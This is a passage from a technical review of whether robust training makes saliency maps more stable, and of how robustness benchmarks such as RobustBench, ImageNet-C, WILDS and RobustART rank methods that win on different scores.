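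Training time mattered much less than the choice of network. In the example Duan and colleagues describe, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 epochs were almost the same. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons of training methods, which usually use the same network and dataset. But the checkpoints all came from one training run with one loss, whereas those comparisons involve different ways of training the network.

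Kiourti and colleagues tried to make the ranking of attribution methods independent of the model. They argue that two images are not similar for this purpose merely because they look alike, since the model may treat them differently. Their score averages the distance between maps over images that are close to the original and also have nearly the same score for the predicted class:

output-similarity robustness = average over similar x′ of ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖

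They find such images by training a separate small image generator for each test image, which takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

One study compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. On small photographs, an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good network (83.9% accuracy) and fourth on the bad one (56.9%). On chest X-rays, the same measure ranked guided backpropagation third on one network and last on the other. The new score ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks.

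However, differences in scale alone could keep the order constant, so a constant order does not prove that a measure is better. The formula uses the raw distance between maps, which gives an attribution method that produces small values an advantage on every network. A method can also be stable without being faithful. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method and the least faithful.

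Kiourti and colleagues also want to judge the attribution method without the model's influence, whereas someone comparing robustness methods wants to measure that influence and so has to hold the attribution method fixed.

### When the prediction changes as well

If a perturbation changes the predicted class, the map for the new prediction should usually change too. Even slight random noise can change the class. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06.

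Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore compare maps only when the predicted class stays the same. They report that in some conditions the prediction changed in up to 99% of pairs before this filter was applied. The size of the problem is hard to judge, partly because their figures conflict. Their breakdown by perturbation implies that no dataset could keep more than about 41% of its pairs on average, but their breakdown by dataset gives 63% for ImageNet. They also ran small photographs from CIFAR-10 through networks that still had ImageNet's 1,000 output classes, and those predictions may be unusually easy to change.

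The filter can bias a comparison between arms because more pairs pass it in a more robust arm. Suppose the baseline's prediction stays the same on 60 of 100 pairs, with an average map correlation of 0.80. A robust arm also averages 0.80 on those 60 pairs, but its prediction stays the same on 30 harder pairs as well, where it averages 0.50. Its overall average is 0.70, so it looks less stable than the baseline only because more of its pairs passed the filter.

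Scoring both arms on the 60 pairs that they both keep gives 0.80 for each. Elangovan and Ting similarly select only images that all three networks classified correctly. The drawback is that the most fragile arm determines which images count, and this excludes the 30 harder pairs, where the robust arm's maps were least stable. Reporting how many pairs each arm keeps, and its stability on those outside the shared 60, would show this effect.

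## Does robust training make saliency maps more stable?

Robust training can make saliency maps more stable, but how much depends on what the training protects. In experiments from 2019, adversarially trained networks had maps that were harder to manipulate than those of ordinary networks. Methods that target the maps directly often did better, but they usually reduced accuracy somewhat. Much less evidence links stable maps to high accuracy under natural shifts. A map can also stay perfectly stable while the model relies on a feature that will no longer predict the label after the shift.

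### Robust networks have maps that resemble the image

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look cleaner than those of ordinary networks and show parts of the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues explain this in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) by relating the map to the distance between an image and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

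Take a linear classifier that computes a score z·x from an image x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation e changes the score by z·e. For a perturbation of a given length, this change is largest when e points along z, where its size is ‖z‖‖e‖. The score must change by |z·x| to reach zero, so

distance to the boundary = |z·x| / ‖z‖

Etmann and colleagues measure how closely a gradient map matches its image with

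alignment = |x·∇f| / ‖∇f‖

where f is the score. For the linear classifier, ∇f is simply z, so the two formulas are identical. For example, take an image with two pixels, (3, 4). A classifier with weights (1, 0) has a distance and an alignment of 3. With weights (3, 4), both are 5, the largest value possible for this image.

However, alignment is different from stability. A linear classifier has the same gradient map, z, for every image, so both classifiers in this example have perfectly stable maps even though one is more robust at this image. In the linear case, where robustness and alignment are exactly equal, robustness therefore has no effect on stability.

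The equality fails if the classifier adds a constant b to its score. The constant moves the boundary but leaves the map unchanged, so the distance can exceed the alignment by up to |b|/‖z‖. ReLU networks have a similar constant, which comes from their bias terms and differs between the network's linear regions.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on real networks by training 16 classifiers on digits and fine-tuning several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They varied the networks' robustness by changing the weight of a penalty on the gradient of the loss, rather than by using adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. It also rose on the digits, but levelled off among the most robust networks.

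The relation between distance and alignment was weaker for individual images. The two were highly correlated across the digits, but the researchers saw no correlation across ImageNet images within a network. On ImageNet, the product x·∇f was negative about as often as it was positive, so median alignment rose because the values spread further on both sides of zero. Alignment is therefore a reasonable way to compare those networks, but a poor guide to which images are safe from attack.

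Robustness could still lead to stability indirectly. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that their penalty made the ImageNet networks more like linear models, whose maps are the same for every image. In support, they found that the constant part made up a shrinking share of the score difference between the two leading classes, although it grew on the digits. But a small constant part does not show that the slopes change slowly from one image to the next, as a stable map requires.

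Other work has compared the maps only by eye. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) shows less noisy maps for robust features on CIFAR-10 but does not measure the maps' stability.

### Adversarial training protects maps, but only partly

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, measured stability directly. They also showed why adversarial training should help somewhat. Their argument uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in the loss L between an image x and an altered copy x′ among the pixels:

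IGᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · average of ∂L/∂xᵢ along the line from x to x′

These shares add up to L(x′) − L(x). Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within reach of the attacker, which is the same as minimising

L(x) + max over x′ of Σ IGᵢ

The sum can be small even when the individual shares are large. If one pixel contributes +5 and another −5, the loss does not change, and adversarial training sees nothing to correct. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore add up the absolute values, which gives 10 in this case:

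L(x) + λ · max over x′ of Σ |IGᵢ|

They call this method IG-NORM. A second method, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the same sum of absolute values to the loss on the altered image, so it defends both the prediction and the attributions. For a one-layer classifier, IG-NORM with λ = 1 is identical to adversarial training, because the worst attack moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. All the shares then have the same sign, so none cancel out.

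The experiments covered digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. The researchers used only correctly classified images and attacked each image's Integrated Gradients map without changing the predicted class. The results below are for clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and flowers. Top-k overlap is the share of the most important pixels that remain among the most important after the attack, and rank correlation is Kendall's tau between the pixel rankings before and after the attack.

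| Dataset and arm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-k overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, baseline | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% | 0.461 |
| Clothing, adversarial training | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% | 0.625 |
| Clothing, IG-NORM | 85.13% | 65.95% | 59.22% | 0.617 |
| Clothing, IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% | 0.675 |
| Flowers, baseline | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
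| Flowers, adversarial training | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
| Flowers, IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.759 |
| Flowers, IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |

Adversarial training raised the overlap on all four datasets, from 8% to 56% on flowers and by smaller amounts elsewhere. This is good evidence that training a network to resist attacks on its predictions can also make its saliency maps more stable. The two attribution methods raised the overlap further on every dataset, but adversarial training had higher accuracy under attack than either method on three of the four datasets.

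Clean accuracy and top-k overlap rank the four arms in nearly opposite orders, with a tau of −0.67 on every dataset. Much of this disagreement comes from the baseline, which always has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest overlap. Accuracy under attack predicts overlap better, but not reliably, with a tau of 0.33 on digits and clothing, 0 on traffic signs and 0.67 on flowers.

Chen, Wu and colleagues say that their methods consistently beat adversarial training on attribution robustness. That is true of top-k overlap, but IG-NORM has a lower rank correlation than adversarial training on both datasets in the table. Some gaps in clean accuracy are also tiny. The flower accuracies are consistent with a test set of 136 images, which would put adversarial training only two images ahead of IG-SUM-NORM.

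Their training did not fully achieve its aim either. The attribution penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped. Deeper networks were also unstable to train. The researchers suspect that the method's need for second derivatives is part of the problem. Better optimisation might produce more stable maps, but its effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

Later work also connects the two kinds of training. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) describes attributional robustness as an extension of the adversarial training objective. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares methods by the largest change an attack can make to a saliency map, along with validation accuracy, training time and design constraints. It does not compare their accuracy under natural shift.

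### Training for stability directly

A saliency ranking changes when a less important pixel overtakes a more important one. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), base their training method, R2ET, on the gap between two such pixels. Let Iᵢ(x) be the map's value at pixel i, and let Hᵢ be the list of rates at which that value changes as each input pixel changes. A small perturbation δ then changes the gap between pixels i and j by about

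(Hᵢ − Hⱼ)·δ

The ranking of the two pixels is therefore safe as long as

‖δ‖ < (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where the maximum covers all nearby images. If the gap is 0.3 and the maximum is 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can swap the pixels. Halving the curvature doubles this safe distance, but halving the gap as well cancels the gain.

Thickness, the measure behind R2ET, extends this idea to the whole map. It takes every pair made up of one pixel in the top k and one outside it, follows the gap along the line from the image to a perturbed copy, and averages over the line, the copies and the pairs. A high value means that the top pixels stay well ahead of the others throughout the neighbourhood. Computing it during training would be slow, so R2ET uses the terms of a lower bound:

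L(x) − λ₁ · (sum of the gaps) + λ₂ · ‖H‖

Here H contains the rates of change for all pixels. Chen, Guo and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which the opponent chooses a separate perturbation to narrow each gap, within a shared limit. R2ET replaces the opponent's search with a penalty that needs two extra backward passes, whereas some adversarial methods take around 40 search steps per image. But this opponent attacks the pixel ranking, not the predicted class, so the result does not show that R2ET makes predictions more robust. The gap term even rewards steep slopes at the most important pixels, while a Jacobian penalty reduces all slopes.

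The table shows how many of the top k features stayed in the top k under an attack designed to change the ranking. Adult and Bank are tabular datasets with 28 and 18 features. For both, k is 8, and for the images it is 50. In the digit task, a network predicts whether two images show the same digit.

| Training | Adult | Bank | Digit pairs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
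| Smooth activation in place of ReLU | 97.4% | 95.4% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Curvature penalty | 87.1% | 78.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| Adversarial training against map attacks | 68.4% | 80.0% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| R2ET, gap term only | 97.5% | 100.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| R2ET, both terms | 92.1% | 80.4% | 85.7% | 75.0% |

Smoother activations helped a lot on the two tabular datasets but very little on images. The curvature penalty helped a lot on images but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the tabular datasets. Reducing curvature is therefore not a reliable way to stabilise the top of a saliency ranking, even though curvature is what makes a gradient map change.

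In the R2ET experiments, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on all four datasets. This does not contradict the 2019 results, because the two groups trained against different attacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues included standard adversarial training, which uses attacks on the predicted class. The R2ET researchers trained against attacks on the saliency map, using a fast version of adversarial training to keep the amount of computation comparable.

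Chen, Guo and colleagues also counted how many steps an attacker needed to disrupt a ranking. For images, this meant leaving fewer than 80% of the top pixels in the top k. For R2ET on digit pairs, the number of steps had a correlation of 0.77 with thickness, compared with 0.04 with the size of the curvature. However, they computed thickness with adversarial copies, which gives it an advantage in predicting an attack. When they used random noise instead, the correlation fell to 0.31.

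The loss in accuracy varied. On CIFAR-10, every method had an AUROC within about 0.01 of ordinary training's 0.87. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, R2ET raised the share of top features that stayed at the top after the attack from 45.5% to 71.6%, while AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.717. A variant of R2ET that focuses on the closest pairs of features reached 58.8% with an AUROC of 0.759. The paper's main text says every model reported for this dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.74, but the appendix contradicts this.

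The selection procedure also limits how much accuracy a method can appear to lose. For each method, the researchers set a minimum validation AUROC and chose the model with the most stable maps among those above it. This is sensible for someone who needs a minimum level of accuracy, but it makes the experiment less informative about how accurate the method would be if the researchers had chosen models for accuracy alone.

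The gains do not always carry over to another attribution method. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained R2ET on gradient maps and then attacked maps from Integrated Gradients. On digit pairs, R2ET still had higher overlap than ordinary training (90.4% versus 82.8%). On Adult, it had lower overlap (54.0% versus 71.8%), even though it had higher overlap on gradient maps. The paper's claim that R2ET and its variants have the highest overlap regardless of attribution method is therefore too strong.

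### Stable maps can point to the wrong feature

A stable saliency map may still misrepresent what the model uses, and even an accurate one may show the model relying on the wrong feature. Chen, Wu and colleagues accept that robust attributions need not be correct, but argue that nobody can trust a model whose attributions are brittle.

Tests of whether a saliency map is correct are hard to compare across training methods. With only the gap term, R2ET kept all eight top features in place on the Bank dataset. When features were removed in the map's order, the prediction changed after an average of 34% were gone, compared with 23% for ordinary training, which suggests a less correct map. But a network with more robust predictions would also need more features removed, even if its map were just as good. R2ET did better, by 0.32 to 0.14, on another test, which measures how much the predicted probability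 changes when the top features are removed.

Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that training for robust attributions could help remove spurious correlations, on the intuition that a model could not reliably attribute its predictions to them. They leave this for future research. This intuition can fail if a network relies on a spurious correlation consistently. Suppose 95% of the bird photographs in a dataset have the usual background for the species, and a network classifies them from the background alone. Its clean accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on birds against the unusual background is 0%. A saliency map that always highlights the background would be stable and would describe the network correctly.

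A model's saliency map can even be more stable when the model relies on the background. Suppose the map has two values, one for the background and one for the bird. The background value is a constant w. The bird value depends on fine details, and a little noise raises it from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Background value w | Map before noise | Map after noise | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.87 |
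| 3 | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0.6) | 0.99 |

The bird value changes by the same amount in both networks, but the large background value in the second network hides the change. Ranking by stability would therefore favour the second network, which relies more on the background. A penalty on unstable maps could likewise make a network rely more on the background during training if both features predict the training labels equally well. The example assumes that the background value is steadier than the bird value, which is plausible for a large area of water or forest but not necessarily true of every spurious feature.

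This could happen in a network like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds. That network was much less accurate in its worst group than on average, but they did not measure the stability of its saliency maps. Replacing the background while keeping the bird would expose the problem, since the prediction should stay the same. A stability test that adds slight noise would not, because the noise doesn't change the background from water to land.

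The location of the highlighted pixels may not reveal the problem either. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied methods that train models with masks to direct them towards the image regions a human expert considers important. These methods improved generalisation under a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. The size of the improvement depended on how severe the shift was.

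Viviano and colleagues found no strong correspondence between how far a model's saliency maps moved towards the expert's regions and how well the model generalised. The two should have corresponded if the improvement came from using the right parts of the image. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. For example, a model might use the lung region in every X-ray but rely on a difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners. Its maps would highlight the lungs for both hospitals without showing that the model was relying on contrast.

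This experiment tested the saliency map's position rather than its stability, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking methods by stability. Still, moving a map to where an expert would look seems a more direct way to fix a model's reasoning than keeping it stable. If the map's position is a poor guide to accuracy under shift, there is little reason to expect its stability to be a good one without separate evidence.

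A saliency map can also stay stable when the prediction changes. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues that changed the predicted class of medical images while keeping the maps visually consistent. Checking only the maps would have missed the failure. Stability scores that exclude images whose predicted class changes would also leave out these cases.

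### Why were the chest X-ray maps less stable?

Few experiments measure clean accuracy, accuracy under natural shift and saliency stability on the same models. Chen, Wu and colleagues report clean accuracy and stability, but they test accuracy under attack rather than under natural shift. Chen, Guo and colleagues also leave out natural shifts, and Viviano and colleagues examine which parts of the image the saliency map highlights, not how stable it is. Rajput does report all three measures, for four chest X-ray networks.

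In that experiment, the three robustness arms had saliency scores 0.014 to 0.046 below the baseline's. Rajput trained each arm only once, so the result needs repeating before it can count as evidence that robust training makes maps less stable.

The explanations below are conjectures, and more than one could be true.

If the training method had no effect on stability, the baseline would still rank first among the four arms one time in four. Training each arm with at least five seeds would show how much the stability score varies. If the score's standard deviation across seeds were 0.03, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.042, and chance could easily produce even the largest gap, 0.046. If the standard deviation across seeds were 0.005, all three gaps would be hard to attribute to chance.

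The baseline might lead on one similarity measure and trail on another. Repetto and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on medical images with reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. Some methods kept the highlighted regions in place, while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. Training arms could differ in the same way. To check, an experimenter could save the maps from every arm and score the same pairs with correlation, top-k overlap and a measure that compares regions. If the arms rank differently across these measures, the original result depends on which one was used.

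The robustness methods may have reduced the gradients more than they reduced the changes in them, so that the maps change less in absolute terms but more relative to their size. Measuring each gradient's length and how much the gradient changes, on the same images and perturbations, would test this. If the relative change is no higher in the models trained with these methods, smaller gradients cannot explain the result for gradient maps.

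Rajput's measurements of embedding drift give this last conjecture some support. Under noise, the average drift in the last feature layer was 22.5 for the baseline, 16.0 for the Jacobian recipe with its feature penalty off, 13.4 for VAT and 9.7 for the Jacobian recipe with the penalty on. All three robustly trained models had steadier features but less stable maps than the baseline. Drift alone does not explain the order of map stability, though, because VAT had the least stable maps but not the lowest drift. Drift also depends on the scale of the features, which the last layer can undo when it computes the class scores, so the experiment would need to measure the gradients of those scores directly.

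## How have benchmarks reported methods that win on different scores?

Public benchmarks compare far more methods than Rajput's four arms. Their designers must choose how to report results when one method wins on clean accuracy and another wins under shift, and that choice determines which disagreements a reader can see. Some sort by one score and print the others beside it. Others correct for clean accuracy, use a separate metric for each dataset, publish several rankings, or combine all the scores into one number.

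### One score decides the order

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers designed to withstand adversarial attacks. Its main CIFAR-10 board sorts them by accuracy under attack and prints clean accuracy in another column. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. RobustBench ranks models separately for attacks that limit the overall size of the change. In April 2026 the main board had 99 entries, none dated later than 2024. These are the top ten and, in last place, an ordinary network:

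| Rank | Entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling-law study, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | Entry 1 with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Scaling-law study, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Robust Principles | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Better Diffusion Models, larger network | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS (several networks combined) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
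| 7 | Entry 4 with MeanSparse added | 93.24% | 68.94% |
| 8 | Adaptive Smoothing (several networks combined) | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| 9 | Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| 10 | Better Diffusion Models, smaller network | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Among the top ten, 29 pairs have the same order on both scores and 16 are reversed, so Kendall's tau is 0.29, compared with 0.45 for the top twenty. Twelve of the 16 reversals involve MixedNUTS or Adaptive Smoothing, which combine networks to get a better balance between the two scores. Tau for the other eight models is 0.71. Adding the ordinary network to the full top ten lowers tau to 0.13, because that network has the third-highest clean accuracy on the leaderboard and zero accuracy under attack. The agreement between the two scores therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

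Researchers' choices about which models to publish and submit can by themselves make the two scores disagree. Suppose the scores are unrelated among all the models researchers train, but researchers submit only models whose percentiles on the two scores, each from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1. Tau among the submitted models is then −0.33, because a model with poor clean accuracy gets onto the board only if it does very well under attack. The real board has a positive tau at the top, probably because larger networks and more training data raise both scores. But the board doesn't show how many models its contributors left out, so it's a poor sample for estimating how the two scores are related in general.

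Only three of the leaderboard's 99 entries are on the Pareto front. For each of the other 96, some other entry is better on both kinds of accuracy. Someone who cares about both could start with those three, though the default order puts them first, sixth and eighth, with the two combined models in the lower places.

Each rank belongs to a particular model rather than to a training method. The decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss appears in 9th place with 20 million synthetic training images and in 49th place, with 57.09% accuracy under attack, on a slightly deeper network without them. The two entries differ by more than ten points, which is more than most neighbouring methods do. Comparing TRADES with Mądry's original adversarial training is fairer because both use a WideResNet-34-10. TRADES is less accurate on clean images (84.92% against 87.14%) but more accurate under attack (53.08% against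 44.04%). *FrameShield* found the opposite pattern in video anomaly detection, so this reversal may not carry over to another task.

Accuracy under attack is also only as reliable as the attack. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, and it uses the best known figure. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse, an operator that researchers add to a network after training, seemed to improve entry 1 from 73.71% to 75.28% and entry 4 from 71.07% to 72.08%. Stronger attacks then brought the two modified networks down to 73.10% and 68.94%, below the originals. The originals might also lose accuracy under a better attack, so the corrected order is provisional. Another defence would be fifth on AutoAttack alone but is 16th on the leaderboard, because a tailored attack lowered its accuracy from 71.28% to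 64.20%.

The CIFAR-10 board is useful to readers concerned about this particular attack, but it doesn't report accuracy under blur, in fog or on images from a new hospital. The method that best resists attacks can also differ on other images. The leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board is a Better Diffusion Models network whose CIFAR-10 counterpart ranks fifth.

### Correcting for clean accuracy

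A model with higher clean accuracy usually has higher accuracy under corruption too, so some benchmarks try to separate the two. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 with two scores that do this to different degrees. Both compare a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each of the 15 corruptions, they average the errors over five strengths and calculate

corruption error = model's error under corruption / AlexNet's error under corruption

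relative corruption error = (model's error under corruption − its clean error) / (the same difference for AlexNet)

Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and its relative version. Lower is better for both. The plain version still rewards clean accuracy, while the relative version measures only how much accuracy the model loses. They can therefore disagree, as in this example with invented figures for a single corruption:

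| Model | Clean error | Error under corruption | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 24% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| B | 36% | 66% | 79% | 75% |

Model A is the better choice for corrupted images because it makes fewer mistakes on them. Model B has the better relative score because it loses 30 points, while Model A loses 36. A classifier that guesses at random would get a perfect relative score of zero, because corruption can't make it worse. Effective robustness avoids part of this problem by comparing a model with others of similar clean accuracy.

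Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much each corruption counts. Suppose AlexNet's error is 90% under noise and 50% under a change in brightness. Model C has errors of 60% and 40%, and model D has errors of 72% and 30%. C has the lower average error (50% against 51%), but D has the lower mCE (70% against 73%), because each percentage point of error counts for more on corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. C is the better choice if the two corruptions are expected equally often.

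In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort robustness methods by mCE but also report accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and six other test sets. Nine of the networks they trained are ResNet-50s, so the architecture is nearly constant. The table below gives part of their results. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Method | Main change | Clean | ImageNetV2 | mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
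|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Random colour, frequency and spatial changes | 76.64% | 64.37% | 57.62 | 2.07% | 16.28% |
| DeepAugment | Distorted image-processing network | 76.58% | 64.77% | 60.27 | 3.62% | 16.88% |
| ANT | Noise learned to mislead the network | 76.38% | 63.99% | 63.21 | 1.23% | 16.57% |
| AugMix | Mixtures of simple edits | 77.81% | 65.60% | 64.14 | 4.04% | 17.21% |
| APR | Altered strength of spatial frequencies | 76.28% | 64.78% | 64.89 | 4.18% | 16.78% |
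| SIN+IN | Added style-transferred images | 75.46% | 63.50% | 67.73 | 2.47% | 16.17% |
| Debiased | Images with conflicting shape and texture | 77.21% | 65.10% | 70.98 | 3.28% | 16.99% |
| BlurPool | Blurring before internal grids shrink | 77.79% | 64.81% | 74.38 | 2.23% | 18.28% |
| AdvProp | Adversarial images, normalised separately | 76.64% | 64.35% | 77.64 | 2.83% | 16.82% |

The methods' ranking by clean accuracy is fairly similar to their ranking on ImageNetV2 (tau = 0.58) but almost unrelated to their ranking by mCE (tau = −0.03). This fits the earlier evidence that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on a re-collected set of photographs much better than it predicts the effect of a method built for corruptions. The top method also differs by score, with PRIME first on mCE, AugMix on ImageNetV2, APR on ImageNet-A and BlurPool on ObjectNet.

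Every network has its lowest accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a worst-shift score over these test sets would repeat the ImageNet-A column. That ranking has a tau of 0.08 with clean accuracy and puts PRIME eighth. It is an odd basis for choosing a method, because the dataset's makers selected images for being hard for this same architecture. A reader who has all the columns can notice this and leave ImageNet-A out.

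A method can also do well on a test set because it trained on similar data. SIN+IN gets 59.37% on Stylized-ImageNet, while none of the other eight ResNet-50s gets more than 15%. Mao and colleagues point out that SIN+IN trains on style-transferred images that overlap with that test set. Its results on the other test sets are much less remarkable.

The table also has no ResNet-50 with ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much any method improved on that baseline. The ranks depend partly on who trained the network. The official AdvProp model has an mCE of 70.81, almost seven points better than the version that Mao and colleagues trained. Using it would move AdvProp from ninth place to seventh.

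### A separate metric for each dataset

WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice and uses a metric suited to each task. For satellite images, it uses accuracy in the region where the model does worst. For Camelyon17, it uses ordinary accuracy at a hospital absent from training. For wildlife photographs, it uses an F1 score averaged over species, because a model could otherwise do well by recognising only the common animals.

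The product-review dataset uses the model's accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. This still measures accuracy for poorly served reviewers, but chance lowers it less than it lowers the minimum over many reviewers.

The scores have no common unit, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether a gain of 0.05 in F1 on wildlife photographs outweighs a loss of two points in the worst region. They can count the datasets on which a method beats ordinary training, but this ignores the size of the differences. A method that gains half a point on seven datasets and loses 20 points on three would win the count by seven to three. This is a minor problem for a developer with one application, because the dataset most similar to that application is a better guide than any total.

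### Several rankings side by side

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, published separate rankings for clean images, adversarial attacks and several kinds of natural change. They compared 49 standard architectures and gave them the same training settings, so the comparison is between network designs rather than training methods. These are some of the top fives:

| Test | Top five, best first | Also in the clean top five |
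|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152, Swin-B | – |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101, RepVGG-B3 | 3 |
| ImageNet-A | Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, Swin-S, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152 | 4 |
| Different image decoders and resizing | EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101, ResNet-152 | 2 |
| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16, ViTAE-T | 0 |

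The architecture that ranks first on clean images also ranks first on ImageNet-C, but none of the five best on clean images is among the five best under AutoAttack. This missing overlap could equally mean that clean accuracy and resistance to attack conflict or that they are unrelated, because two random sets of five out of 49 architectures have nothing in common 57% of the time. The overlap between the top fives on clean images and ImageNet-C is stronger evidence that the scores are related, because two random sets would share three or more architectures only about 0.5% of the time. These probabilities are rough because architectures come in families that tend to rank together.

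Printing only the top five also hides the size of the gaps and the rest of the ranking. A developer whose network ranks 12th on clean images can't tell from such a list whether it ranks 13th or 40th under attack.

Tang and colleagues found that, among networks of similar size, convolutional networks did best on natural changes, followed by Transformers and then MLP-Mixers. Under attack, Transformers did best, followed by MLP-Mixers and then convolutional networks. The tau between these two orders is −0.33. The effect of training also depended on the family. Adversarial training made Transformers and MLP-Mixers more robust to every kind of change tested, but the paper does not claim this for convolutional networks. A ranking of training methods on ResNet-50 may therefore be a poor guide for someone who uses a Transformer.

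#### Quality against stability in driving

A more recent benchmark outside image classification gives one ranking for performance and another for how well performance holds up. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict where nearby road users will move. It split one collection of about 45,000 driving scenes in three ways. The first test set had unusually many irrelevant road users, which were then removed from the scenes. The second had the most safety-critical scenes, and the third had unusual road layouts.

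Both scores are ratios of errors:

quality = error of a simple reference model / model's error

stability = model's error without a shift / model's error with the shift

The score for each error measure is the square root of the product of its ratios on familiar and held-out scenes. The overall score is the average over five measures, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The simple reference, NAIVE, uses only the vehicle's own past movement, without a map or information about other road users. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three shifts.

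| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| NAIVE | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues describe the quality and stability rankings as close to inverses, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Much of this negative correlation comes from NAIVE, which ranks last on quality and first on stability. Among the other four models, tau is −0.33, and two unrelated scores would give a value that low or lower about 38% of the time. Each model also had only one training run per benchmark.

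The result also depends on one of the three shifts, the unusual road layouts. These are mostly long, straight roads, where a model doesn't need a map. NAIVE made smaller errors on them than on ordinary scenes, so its stability there was 1.19. Without the road-layout benchmark, NAIVE falls to fourth on stability, and tau between quality and stability rises to +0.4. The near-inverse order therefore reflects the choice of shifts more than a general conflict between performing well and staying stable.

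A model can also be unstable and still be the safest on a particular measure. In the safety-critical scenes, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45%, from 0.022 to 0.032, while NAIVE's rose by 8%, from 0.049 to 0.053. AutoBot's predictions still collided less often than those of any other model. Publishing both rankings shows this conflict, but anyone choosing a model to avoid collisions would need the original rates, because neither combined score contains them in a usable form.

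### Nine scores in one number

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, went furthest in merging scores. They tested 326 published ImageNet models on nine properties. Three are clean accuracy, calibration error and number of parameters. Another three are robustness to attacks, corruptions and new domains such as sketches, each measured as accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy. The last three are class balance (how evenly a model treats the classes), object focus (how independent it is of the background) and shape bias (how often it goes by shape when shape and texture conflict).

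#### What adversarial training changed

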